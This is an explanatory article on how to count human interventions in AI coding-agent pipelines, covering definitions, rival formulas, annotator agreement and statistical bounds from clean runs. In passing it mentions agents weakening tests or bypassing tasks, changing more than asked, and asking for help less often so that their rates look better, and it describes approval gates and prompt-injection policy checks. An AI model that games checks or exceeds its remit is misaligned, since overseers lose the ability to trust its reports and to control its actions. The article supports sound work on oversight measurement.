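# Measuring how much human intervention autonomous software-building pipelines need

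## What counts as a human intervention when agents build and release software

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. It reads files, writes code, runs it, checks the result and tries again. Older coding assistants completed a line or a function for a programmer who did everything else, whereas agents take a written request and can work on it for hours. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an account of a product that a team at OpenAI built entirely with agents, mentions single runs of more than six hours, often while the engineers slept. Makers of agents often call such runs unattended.

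How well the word "autonomous" describes a pipeline depends on how often a person had to step in. This is hard to count because it isn't obvious that answering a question, clicking "approve" and typing in a password belong in the same total, or that the hours somebody spent preparing the run should be left out of it.

A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions, tests and restarts. Usage varies, and Gabriel Chua of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), counts the harness as part of the agent. A run is one attempt at one task, which ends when the software is released, the attempt fails or somebody abandons it. Zhong and Zhu (2026) call this an episode in *AI Harness Engineering*. An intervention is any act by a person during a run that changes what the agent does or lets it continue. A run is unattended if nobody intervenes between start and finish, even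 if somebody watches the whole time.

### One small application, from request to release

Suppose a tennis club wants a web page where members can book a court. The pipeline from this request to a working page has seven stages: specification, code, build, tests, review, deployment, and monitoring.

Specification turns the club's two sentences into requirements precise enough to build and test. An agent can draft these, but it soon has to ask or guess about something only the club knows, such as whether a member may hold two bookings at once. It then writes the code for the page, the login and the table of bookings. To do this it needs to install packages and run commands, and depending on the settings, a person may have to allow each one. Someone watching may also stop the agent if they notice it has started on a payment system nobody wanted. The build combines the source code with outside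 packages into something a server can run. Problems at this stage are mostly routine, such as a failed download or two packages that won't work together. An agent can often fix them, though a person may need to restart a hung process.

Next the agent writes and runs tests, for instance to check that two members who press the button in the same second do not both get court 3. People can help a lot at this stage without touching the code, by pointing to the right test or explaining what a failure means. In review, a person or agent other than the author looks over the change, which usually arrives as a pull request (a proposed set of edits to the shared code). On Lopopolo's team, agents do nearly all the reviewing, and people may look at a pull request but don't have to.

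Deployment puts the page on a public server. The agent needs a login for the hosting company, perhaps a code from somebody's phone, and often the consent of whoever is responsible for the service. In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) examined research prototypes and commercial products for testing and releasing software automatically. They found that agents patch code and rerun tests, while people control deployment policy, approval gates and the definition of the pipeline. No agent in the systems they examined could change those without human approval. They relied partly on vendors' public documentation, which they admit may be incomplete. They also found that people control merging, the step that accepts a change into the shared code, but Lopopolo's agents often merge their own pull requests.

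After release, an agent can monitor the logs, notice that bookings are failing, and write a fix or alert the engineer on call. Barnes and colleagues warn that the repair may take longer if nobody has settled whether the agent or the engineer is in charge. The run is over by this point, so nothing the engineer does counts as an intervention in it. If the engineer sends an agent to fix the fault, that is a new run with its own count.

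### Sorting the interventions

Here is how some of the club's interventions differ:

| What the person does | Who starts it | Purpose | Avoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that members may hold only one booking | The agent asks | Information | Depends on what the request could have included |
| Stops work on the payment system | The person interrupts | Correction | Yes |
| Reads out a login code from a phone | The agent asks | Credentials | Usually not, if the hosting company insists on it |
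| Signs off the public release | A rule demands it | Approval | No |
| Restarts a frozen harness | The person interrupts | Restart | Yes |

The largest body of data on who starts interventions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on half a million completed turns of its coding agent, Claude Code, and half a million interruptions by users. Anthropic used Claude, the agent's underlying model, to sort them by reason. When the agent stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Missing credentials or access accounted for 12% of stops and requests for approval for 11%. Users interrupted to supply technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because they found the agent slow, hanging or excessive in 17%. In another 7%, they had enough help to continue alone. A simple count of interruptions would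 not distinguish this last group from the corrections.

Each time a person approves an agent's action, that counts as an intervention because it lets the agent continue. Claude Code's default settings require a person to approve each action, but the user can switch these prompts off. By contrast, some approvals are required by a law, a policy or a platform, however capable the agent is. An approval also doesn't show that the person exercised judgement. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code.

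*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) breaks down interventions in actual runs by purpose. Across six programs, a user stepped in 29 times, for about five minutes each time, always with written guidance and never with code. Ten interventions clarified the task, seven clarified the workflow (for instance, to keep going as long as there is progress), six corrected an agent that had gone off track, and three were restarts after timeouts or token limits. These counts add up to 26, not 29, but the 17 clarifications, which supplied information, are more than half of either total. The developers in Wu's survey described more trouble. As reasons for stepping in, 65% named an agent that had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, 54% a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% an agent that changed more than they had asked for. The survey recorded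 which reasons applied, not how often each came up, so the two sets of figures don't really conflict. The categories also overlap, since correcting a misunderstanding often means clarifying the task late.

Deployment brings different obstacles if the agent has to click through a hosting company's website. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), users of web-browsing agents stepped in to handle captchas and awkward menus as well as to correct mistakes.

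Avoidability is the hardest to judge because it depends on a run that never happened. An intervention is avoidable if a more capable agent or a better harness would have made it unnecessary. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), a paper on automatic monitors for coding agents, has a usable test. A moment is a "redirect" if the agent's next action threatens the task and some guidance would let it recover alone, and a "hard pause" if progress depends on information, authorization or preferences that the agent cannot have. Stopping the payment system is a redirect and looks avoidable. The question about double bookings is a hard pause, but the agent lacked the answer only because nobody had put it in the request, so even this label depends on what people did beforehand.

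Zhong and Zhu go further and interpret much human help as a symptom of a missing part in the harness. If a person has to tell the agent which file to open, the harness selects context badly; if a person has to check the final behaviour, the harness lacks a way to verify it. They propose logging every intervention, whether it was avoidable, and which gap in the harness it points to. They illustrate the proposal with one small login program, but whoever keeps such a log does have to defend each entry, and entries can be disputed. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent publish an app in Apple's App Store. They did not count a harness crash against the agent, and flagged this as a judgement call. The same crash was avoidable if "avoidable" includes anything a better harness would have prevented.

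### Work before and after the run

People also open accounts, write instructions and tests, and make trial runs to make a run possible. Afterwards, they repair the output to make it usable. Counts of interventions leave out both setup and repair, though either can take a lot of work. Lopopolo writes that early progress was slow because the agents' environment was underspecified, and that the engineers' main job became building what the agents lacked. For a while, the team also spent every Friday, a fifth of the working week, cleaning up poor code the agents had written.

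A team can therefore lower its count without saving anyone any work. Suppose the tennis page takes seven interventions of ten minutes each: four questions, a login, a correction and the club's sign-off. The team throws the result away and starts again with the same model. This time it writes the four answers into the instructions, forbids payment features, stores the login where the agent can read it, and tells the agent to make its own choice whenever it is in doubt. The agent now stops only for the sign-off. Afterwards somebody has to find and undo several of its choices. With invented but not outlandish figures:

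| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Setup work | 20 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Interventions | 7 (70 minutes) | 1 (10 minutes) |
| Repair work | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Human time in all | 100 minutes | 120 minutes |

The team can truthfully report that the only intervention left was a required gate, and it has spent twenty minutes more than before.

Moving work forward is sometimes legitimate, though. If the instructions serve the next ten clubs, 65 minutes of setup is time well spent. Lopopolo's team eventually replaced its Friday work with written rules and background agents that look for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. The value of the setup depends on whether it gets reused, which a count from one run can't show.

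A harness can also send an agent's questions to another agent instead of a person. In the translation project, the agents raised 125 requests for a decision. An agent standing in for the user settled 96 of them, and the other 29 reached a person. This saves people work if the stand-in answered well, but someone will have to fix the results of any bad answers.

### Why people want the number

The most practical reason to count interventions is staffing. An engineer can look after many runs if each needs one answer a day, but hardly more than one if it needs an answer every ten minutes. Lopopolo calls human time and attention the only truly scarce resource in a team that began with three engineers and merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months. But the number of interventions is a poor measure of attention. In Wu's survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed,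 and no intervention count includes the time spent watching. Half of all respondents said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding.

A low intervention count is ambiguous evidence of safety, because the agent may be reliable or the person may have stopped checking its work. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Anthropic argues that oversight depends on people being able to step in when it matters, which doesn't require them to approve every action. Barnes and colleagues propose that evaluations report both how often people override an agent and how often its repairs succeed.

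Buyers and researchers who want to compare products mostly lack the records to do so. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) examines what happens to code from different agents, using a public collection of pull requests that does not show how closely anyone supervised each one. The study therefore classifies four products as "human-supervised" and only Devin as "fully-autonomous", relying on the vendor's description of Devin. Any difference between the groups might come from the level of supervision or from something else about Devin.

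Predicting when agents will complete tasks unaided requires intervention rates as well as success rates, because success rates alone make agents look more autonomous than they are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on tasks the company's researchers gave to coding agents generally rose between January and July. It also reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

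### Autonomy belongs to the deployment

A low count of human interventions can reflect an agent's design rather than its model's capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without the user, and grade it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that autonomy is a design decision, they describe how one model, with the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, would work at each level. With the user as operator, the agent leaves the planning to the user and offers summaries on demand. With the user as consultant, it plans and does the research itself and comes back for feedback. The number of human acts would differ greatly between these two cases, even though the model is equally capable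 in both.

Anthropic reaches a similar view from its usage data, finding that autonomy results from the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed. The rules of the place where the agent works also affect autonomy. A hobbyist may let an agent publish the tennis page with every approval prompt switched off, while a bank using the same model would require several people to approve the release.

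Wu and colleagues tried to measure how much depends on the user by asking developers to rate how independently they let agents work on eleven activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Neither explains the remaining 70.3%, which may include measurement error and the habits of particular developers with particular activities. The ratings are also self-reported, and the sample was not meant to be representative. Still, two developers who gave the same agent the same job would probably record different numbers of interventions.

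Some things that matter about a deployment can't be chosen in this way. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates whether a person must approve an action from whether anyone can undo it. The club can decide who has to approve the deletion of its booking records, but it can recover them only if there is a backup.

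## Formulas for counting interventions, and what each leaves out

To calculate an intervention rate, researchers have to decide which human actions to count, what to divide that count by, and which runs to include. They make these choices differently, so they can calculate rates from the same log that differ by a factor of two or more, even though each rate is correct.

### One log, several rates

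Suppose a team has an agent build and release twenty small applications, one run each, and logs every intervention. The figures are invented:

| Runs | Outcome | Interventions in each run | Interventions in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Released | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Released | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Released | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | Abandoned | 4 | 12 |

The simplest rate is an average over runs. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how agents work and how to evaluate them, writes it as

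$$\text{InterventionRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

where N is the number of runs and h stands for the human involvement in each. If h is the number of interventions, the team's rate is 21/20, or 1.05 per run. If h only marks whether anybody stepped in at all, the rate is 8/20, or 0.40. Someone who reads "intervention rate: 0.40" needs to know which of these it is.

If the team leaves out the three runs it abandoned, nine interventions remain over 17 released applications, or 0.53 per run, about half the original rate. The abandoned runs were 15% of the total but accounted for 12 of the 21 interventions. Real logs may well be lopsided in the same way, since people have more reasons to step in when a run is going badly. A team can drop abandoned runs unintentionally by starting its count from a list of released products. The same omission would let the team in this example report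 that 71% of its applications (12 of 17) needed no intervention, when only 60% of its attempts (12 of 20) ended in a release without intervention.

Even when every run is counted, a team can lower its rate by giving up sooner. If the team had abandoned each of the three bad runs after one intervention instead of four, its rate would have fallen from 1.05 to 0.60 without any additional releases. The rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of runs that succeeded.

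### Completion within a budget of help

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two measures that take success into account. Their concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Their defence labels data as trusted or untrusted, and software outside the model checks each of the agent's tool calls against a policy. Only the calls that fail the check need a person's approval. Writing v for the number of such calls in a task, they define

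$$\text{HITL load} = \sum_{\text{completed tasks}} v_i$$

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{number of tasks completed with } v_i \le k}{\text{number of all tasks}}$$

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". The load is a total over successful tasks only, while TCR@k divides by all tasks, including failures.

Both measures work for ordinary interventions too. In the twenty runs, the load is 9, TCR@0 is 12/20, or 0.60, TCR@1 is 0.75, and TCR@3 is 0.85. The curve stays flat for larger k because the other three runs were abandoned despite four interventions each. The curve is more useful than an average because a manager who can spare one intervention per application can see that three quarters of the runs would finish with no more than that.

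The curve also helps prevent an unfair comparison. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared defended agents at TCR@0 with undefended agents that in effect had unlimited approvals. Part of the apparent performance loss from the defence was due to the difference in k.

HITL load is harder to interpret on its own, since an agent that completes nothing has a load of zero. Suppose the team had rescued each of its three abandoned runs with six interventions. The load would triple, from 9 to 27, even though the team would then release all twenty applications.

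The researchers counted only successful tasks because no people took part in their experiments. They ran agents on benchmark tasks, counted the calls that failed the policy check, and assumed that a person would have approved each one. That assumption is plausible for successful tasks. In most failed tasks, however, the agent kept retrying actions that failed the check without making progress, and a real user would soon have stopped it. Counting those calls would have recorded approvals that nobody would have given. This is a good reason to exclude failed tasks from a simulation, but it doesn't apply to a log of real interventions like the team's, where somebody did step in four times on each abandoned run.

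A single intervention can also cover very different amounts of work. In one of the paper's examples, an agent working through a ten-item to-do list in an email can ask the user to approve each action separately, or to vouch for the email once and then carry out all ten alone. Vouching for the email cuts the count from ten to one, but the user must judge whether the whole email is safe, and a mistake affects everything the agent does with it. The measures also omit corrections, answers and restarts, because v counts only failed policy checks.

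### Dividing by steps

Runs differ enormously in length, which is a reason to divide by the number of steps instead. *AI Agent Systems* also gives this version, dividing total interventions across all runs by total steps. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robotic manipulation, calculates the share of steps with an intervention in each run and then averages those shares. The two methods can give very different results. If one run has 5 interventions in 10 steps and another has 5 in 990, the pooled rate is 1%, while the average of the two runs' rates is about 25%. The pooled rate mostly reflects the longer run, while the average gives both runs equal weight despite their difference in length.

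Dividing interventions by the number of steps an agent takes gives a small number. In *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out a study of copper-zinc alloys over several weeks, from the research question to the manuscript. People intervened 16 times and the agents made 13,679 tool calls, or one intervention per 855 calls. That sounds close to full autonomy, and quite different from "16 interventions in one run". An agent that splits the same work into more and smaller commands will improve its rate per step without needing fewer interventions.

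*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* uses steps to describe how people share work with an agent. Twenty participants each did twenty tasks in a web browser alongside an agent, and could take over at any point. The study defines an intervention as an unbroken stretch in which the person performs the actions, and computes for each participant

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{interventions}}{\text{all actions}} \qquad \text{intensity} = \frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent actions}}$$

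$$\text{handback rate} = \frac{\text{interventions after which the agent acts again}}{\text{all interventions}}$$

Say the agent takes four actions, the person two, the agent three more, and the person the last one. That makes two interventions in ten actions, so the frequency is 0.20. The person took three actions and the agent seven, so the intensity is 3/7, or 0.43. The person gave control back after one of the two interventions, so the handback rate is 0.50.

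Handback shows whether people return control to the agent after intervening, which the other measures miss. One group of participants intervened rarely and late, but then tended to finish the task themselves. By frequency alone, they would look much like the group that left nearly everything to the agent. In a software pipeline, a developer who takes over at deployment and does the rest by hand also adds just one intervention to the log. The measure is crude, though, because both that developer and someone who only clicks the last "confirm" button score zero. Answering a question or approving an action would not count, because an intervention here means acting in the agent's place.

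This study defines "intensity" in two ways. The formula divides human actions by agent actions, but a table describes the measure as the percentage of all actions that were human. In the example above, the formula gives 0.43 and the table's description gives 0.30. For the whole dataset, with 1,476 human and 2,748 agent actions, they give 54% and 35%. The table reports 22% for standard tasks and 16% for tasks the participants chose, so those figures must come from a different selection of the data or a different way of averaging. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, also uses the human share of all steps but calls it the "human intervention rate", a name that elsewhere means interventions per run. It sensibly warns that a higher rate means more human involvement, not necessarily better performance.

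### Sorting interventions before counting them

All of these measures treat a correction and a signature alike, or leave one of them out. Zhong and Zhu instead sort the interventions first and count only those in which a person did something the harness should have done:

$$\text{M-HIR} = \frac{\text{missing-harness interventions}}{\text{total episodes}}$$

The missing-harness human intervention rate (M-HIR) is the number of interventions attributed to gaps in the harness, divided by the number of episodes, or runs. It depends on the proposed intervention log, which also records how burdensome each intervention was. If a team logs 21 interventions over 20 runs and attributes 14 of them to gaps in the harness, its M-HIR is 14/20, or 0.70.

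M-HIR counts only some avoidable interventions, since a more capable model could have made others unnecessary. Zhong and Zhu's scheme classes failures of the model's own reasoning separately when the harness was adequate. M-HIR is therefore useful to people who build harnesses, but an agent could score close to zero and still need a lot of help.

They pair the measure with five labels for how a run ended:

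| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Autonomous verified success | The software meets the requirements, the run produced enough evidence of this, and nobody stood in for the harness |
| Assisted verified success | The result is correct, but key progress or checking depended on a person |
| Unverified success | The result seems to work, but the agent did not produce enough evidence itself |
| Failed | Required behaviour is missing, the change breaks tests, or there is no usable change |
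| Unsafe or invalid | The agent weakened tests, made destructive unrelated edits or bypassed the task |

The distinction between verified and unverified success matters for counting human work, because if an agent hands over working code without evidence that it works, somebody still has to check it after the run.

Zhong and Zhu tried out the labels on four harnesses, each adding to the one before. H0 gives the agent only the task and the code. H1 adds a list of tools and test commands, and H2 adds project documentation and a file for tracking the state of the task. H3 adds procedures for reproducing the bug, diagnosing it and checking each requirement. The task was to make a small login program respond to an empty password with "Password is required" instead of "Invalid credentials". They ran it once with each harness, and the agent produced a working fix all four times.

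The paper labels the H0 and H3 runs autonomous verified successes, and the H1 and H2 runs unverified successes. The H0 label contradicts the paper's own rule, which classes a fix that passes the checks without an internal verification procedure as an unverified success. H0 has no such procedure by design, and the evaluators ran the checks. The full test suite succeeded at H0 but timed out at the higher levels, which might explain the label, but the rule does not accept a finished test suite as a substitute, and H3 earned its label despite the timeout. Correcting the H0 label would leave H3, the richest harness, as the only one to produce a verified success, whereas the published labels rank it equal to H0, which gives the agent no support.

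One run per level couldn't answer that question anyway, and they present the case as an illustration. Some of the difference in evidence is also built into the design, since only H3 requires the agent to log its diagnosis. They report no value for M-HIR, so it remains a proposal.

Fei and colleagues sort interventions by whether they will recur:

$$H = H_{\text{cap}} + H_{\text{run}}$$

The first term counts one-time "capability building", meaning corrections that the team turned into permanent instructions for the agents. The second counts the oversight that every run needs. They argue that adding the two together overstates how much intervention steady operation needs. For the tennis club's page, storing the hosting login would count toward the first term, and signing off the release would count toward the second.

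Their log is unusually complete, because people could not edit files and could only send recorded guidance or approve and reject proposals. By their categories, 4 of the 16 interventions built capability: three technical corrections, such as a fix for calculations that kept restarting, and one rule for discarding unphysical results. The other 12 were per-run oversight: the original research question, two changes of goal and nine approvals at decision points. (The research question came before the agents started work, so by the definition used in the last section there were 15 interventions, 11 of them per-run.)

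They expect the one-time part to shrink towards zero as later projects reuse the fixes. Over n projects, the average would be 12 + 4/n interventions per project, which falls from 16 for one project to 12.4 for ten. Even if they are right, three quarters of the interventions would remain. Their evidence is that none of the four problems came back during this one project. A new alloy or computing cluster may bring new problems, and nobody has yet counted interventions in a second project.

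It's also not obvious that the remaining twelve interventions are "irreducible", as they call them. One of the nine approvals accepted calculations that had levelled off without fully converging, and another moved computing time from one series of calculations to another. A team that trusted its agents more could let them make these decisions. The split is still a good idea for software pipelines, provided somebody runs the pipeline often enough to see which interventions really stop.

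### Effort that no count of interventions includes

The procedure for recording interventions can change what the count means. *AIPC* (2026), which describes agents that convert AI models to run on Qualcomm's chips, defines manual interventions as points where human correction is required. But it records how often the agent reported that it had finished or failed and asked for confirmation, or asked a person to make a decision. The count therefore goes up when the agent asks for confirmation of work that needs no correction, and the recording rule doesn't cover corrections a person makes without being asked.

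Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, count watching as well as stepping in when they measure an overseer's burden:

$$B = \frac{W + 2I}{N}$$

Here N is the number of runs, W the number that the overseer watched and I the number of interventions in those. If somebody watched all twenty of the team's runs, the burden is (20 + 42)/20, or 3.1. If they watched only the eight in which they intervened, it is 2.5. The weights are a convention, as there is no evidence that an intervention takes exactly twice as much effort as watching a run. Failures in unwatched runs add nothing to the burden, so an overseer can lower it by watching fewer runs. Zavattari and colleagues, whose overseer is itself a program, therefore report both the burden and the number of failures when the overseer watches every run.

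*Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) recommends separately recording the number of interventions, active time, review burden, type of correction, and whether people accepted the result or rolled it back. This seems better than a single weighted score because readers can apply their own weights.

### Do people agree on when to step in?

The discussion so far covers interventions that happened. Terms such as "avoidable" and "missing-harness" also require a judgment about whether an intervention was needed. If careful observers judged the same run differently, those categories would depend as much on the observer as on the agent.

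*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) tested whether people agree on when an agent needs intervention. Three annotators read the record of the 56 actions an agent took to fix a bug in an astronomy library. Working independently with the same instructions, each marked the actions at which someone should have made the agent pause, reconsider its approach or clarify what it was unsure about. The instructions said that intervention should be the exception. The annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action got flags from all three, and only six got flags from two.

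To summarise the agreement, Modgil uses Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much the annotators disagreed with how much they would have disagreed if someone had shuffled their marks at random:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if everybody agrees on everything, 0 if they agree as much as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less than that.

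Six actions got two flags and 17 got one, so the annotators disagreed on 23 of the 56 actions. Three annotators form three pairs, and when one differs from the other two, two of the pairs disagree. The observed disagreement is therefore 23 × 2/3 ÷ 56, or 0.274. The expected disagreement is the chance of getting one flag and one non-flag when drawing two marks at random, without replacement, from all 168. Since 29 of the marks are flags and 139 are not, that chance is 2 × 29 × 139 ÷ (168 × 167), or 0.287. Alpha is 1 − 0.274/0.287, which is 0.047 when calculated from the unrounded values.

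This is barely above chance and far below 0.667, which Krippendorff tentatively suggests as a minimum. Plain percentages would not have shown this. Any two annotators agreed on about 73% of actions on average, but they mostly agreed that nothing was wrong, and randomly shuffling the labels would have produced 71% agreement.

This result shows that agreement can be very poor, but one run is not enough to estimate how poor it usually is. If the annotator with 15 flags had moved three of them to the three actions that both of the others had flagged, alpha would have risen from 0.05 to about 0.30. Most of the disagreement comes from this annotator. The other two reached 0.349 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for pairs, while their scores with the third were 0.092 and −0.181. The instructions may also have contributed. One annotator at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions, and Modgil discarded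 that attempt and had the person start over with a clearer brief.

A larger comparison had more encouraging results. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had three computer science students judge 156 short scenarios in which an agent is about to do something, such as delete a file. For each scenario, they chose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Alpha was 0.543 for whether the agent should act and 0.437 for which of the four responses was right. All three students agreed on 79 scenarios, and seven had no majority. Agreement fell short of Krippendorff's threshold even though judging one described action is probably easier than finding the moment when a long run goes wrong. Pochampally treats the majority's labels as an informed reference point rather than the truth.

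Agreement can also be very high. Zavattari and colleagues compared human annotators with a fixed rule for when an overseer should step in, and found kappas of 0.90 to 0.97. But their agent worked with just three items at a time, and the fault was asking which item the user meant when only one fitted the request, which anyone can check. Real software requests are seldom so clear. For example, whether an agent should have asked if club members may hold two bookings depends on how much the club cares and how easily somebody could change the rule later.

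A more precise definition of "needed" might help. *Learning When and How to Intervene* counts an intervention as needed only if it would improve the chance of completing the task, compared with letting the agent carry on. An intervention doesn't count if it only makes the work tidier or faster, or if it points out a mistake the agent is already fixing. A language model applied this standard to recorded runs with access to how each one continued, but its judgment of what would have happened with the intervention is still a guess.

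Modgil's example shows how much the count depends on the standard for needing an intervention. The agent eventually fixed the bug without help, so if an intervention is needed only when the task would fail without it, none of the 23 actions that at least one annotator flagged needed one. The annotators were judging whether the agent was struggling, which a supervisor who pays for its time could reasonably care about too.

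So a count of the interventions that happened is more reliable than a count of those that were needed. Two people who share a definition and a complete log should both find 21 interventions in the team's twenty runs. But if one attributes 14 of them to gaps in the harness and the other attributes 7, the first will calculate an M-HIR of 0.70 and the second 0.35.

A count of the interventions that happened omits help that was needed but never came. Whether help comes depends partly on whether the agent asks for it. All ten models Pochampally tested stopped to consult the user less often when carrying out a task than when only judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. An agent that asks less often would have a better intervention rate, whether or not it was right to go ahead without asking.

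One way to rely less on opinion is to run the same tasks with and without people. *HAS-Bench* does this with a "rescue rate", the share of tasks that fail when the agent works alone and succeed once a person takes part. This measures what the help achieved on each task as a whole, but not what each intervention contributed. Agents' results also vary between runs, so some of the rescued tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt without help.

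## What one successful run can and cannot show

An agent that has built and released an application once without help may need help the next time. A single run is weak evidence of how often the agent will need help. It can still show that the job is possible, which is why some evaluators defend single runs.

### From clean runs to a success rate

Call a run clean if it ends in a working release and nobody intervened. Suppose a pipeline has the same chance p of a clean run each time, and the outcome of one run has no bearing on the next. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then pⁿ. A low p makes a long clean record unlikely, and the usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce the record less than 5% of the time. The lowest value that remains is the one for which pⁿ = 0.05:

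$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound. The 95% means that bounds calculated this way from many records will exceed the true success rate at most 5% of the time.

| Clean runs, with no failures | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

One clean run only rules out success rates below 5%. Raising that lower bound to 95% takes 59 runs if all are clean, or 93 if one isn't. The team in the last section had 12 clean runs out of 20, so its observed rate is 60% and its lower bound is 39%.

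The 5% convention is strict, and people can choose another. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a commentary on small medical trials, recommends a formula for records with no events that works at any confidence level. At 80% confidence, one clean run still gives a lower bound of only 20% on the rate of clean runs.

These bounds also ignore what people knew before the run. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge by assigning probabilities to the possible values of p beforehand and updating them with the result. If every value of p was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next run will be clean is 2/3 after one clean run. Jeffreys's prior, which is also meant to be neutral, gives 3/4. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions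 when an event has never occurred, and recommend priors that contain real information. If the team starts with all values equally likely and adds its twenty runs, the probability that the next run will be clean is 13/22, or 59%. One more clean run raises this to 14/23, or 61%.

Winkler and his co-authors also argue that deliberately cautious bounds can cause errors in later calculations. A manager who treated the 5% bound as the success rate would hire enough engineers to rescue 19 out of 20 runs, although one clean run is no evidence that the pipeline fails that often.

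### Counting hours instead of runs

The same reasoning works for a rate per hour. Let λ be the average number of interventions per hour, and suppose they come at random, with no hour riskier than any other. Divide T hours into m short slices. The chance of an intervention in any one slice is about λT/m, so the chance that all of them pass without one is (1 − λT/m)ᵐ, which approaches exp(−λT) as the slices get shorter. The highest rate that the 5% convention allows after T clean hours is therefore

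$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda_{\text{high}} = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

because ln 20 is 2.996. This is the rule of three. Doctors use it for side effects: if none of n patients had one, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. For small numbers of patients or runs, 3/n is too rough. It gives 30% for ten runs, where the exact figure is 26%, and an impossible 300% for one.

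Kapoor and colleagues list a run in which OpenAI's Codex agent worked autonomously for 25 hours. If nobody intervened, the upper bound on the intervention rate is 3/25, or 0.12 per hour, so the run is compatible with a long-term average of about one intervention every eight hours.

The length of the run adds no evidence about other runs of the same length. At 0.12 interventions per hour, another 25-hour run has an exp(−3), or 5%, chance of being clean. One clean run of any length gives the same 5% bound for another run of that length. The long run is better evidence about shorter runs, since the same rate gives an 89% chance of completing one hour without an intervention.

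*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, of any report of zero events, how thoroughly people looked for them and how many patients they studied for how long. Both questions apply to agents too. If a log records approvals but not chat messages, somebody could steer the agent by chat all day and the log would still show no interventions. Only the hours the agent spent working should count, because an agent that mostly waits for a reply has few opportunities to go wrong.

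Totals can be misleading without hours, miles or some other measure of exposure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) analyses reports of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode during road tests in California. Waymo reported 224 of these "disengagements" and Zoox 58, but Zoox had about seven times as many per thousand miles (0.593, compared with 0.083 for Waymo).

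### Runs that nobody hears about

The calculations so far assume that the team would have reported the run however it turned out. If a pipeline has a 20% chance of a clean run and the team tries ten times, the chance of at least one clean run is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.89$$

The team will very probably have a success to publish, even though it should expect eight of the ten runs to need help or fail. If readers know only that at least one of ten attempts was clean, the lower bound on the success rate drops from 5% to about 0.5%, because a pipeline that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of at least one clean run in ten. If they don't know how many attempts there were, they can't calculate a bound.

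The choice of task can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of a clean run on booking pages and a 10% chance on each of nine other kinds of application. A team that demonstrates a booking page will probably show a clean run, but the agent's average chance across all ten kinds is 18%.

A team can also make the intervention rate look too low by choosing when the measurement ends. If interventions come at random, once an hour on average, the longest gap between two of them in a hundred-hour log will be about five hours. Applying the rule of three to that gap alone gives an upper bound of 0.6 interventions per hour, well below the true rate of 1. A team that watches a run and ends it while it is still going well introduces the same bias. To avoid this, the team has to fix the end of the run in advance or let the task determine it.

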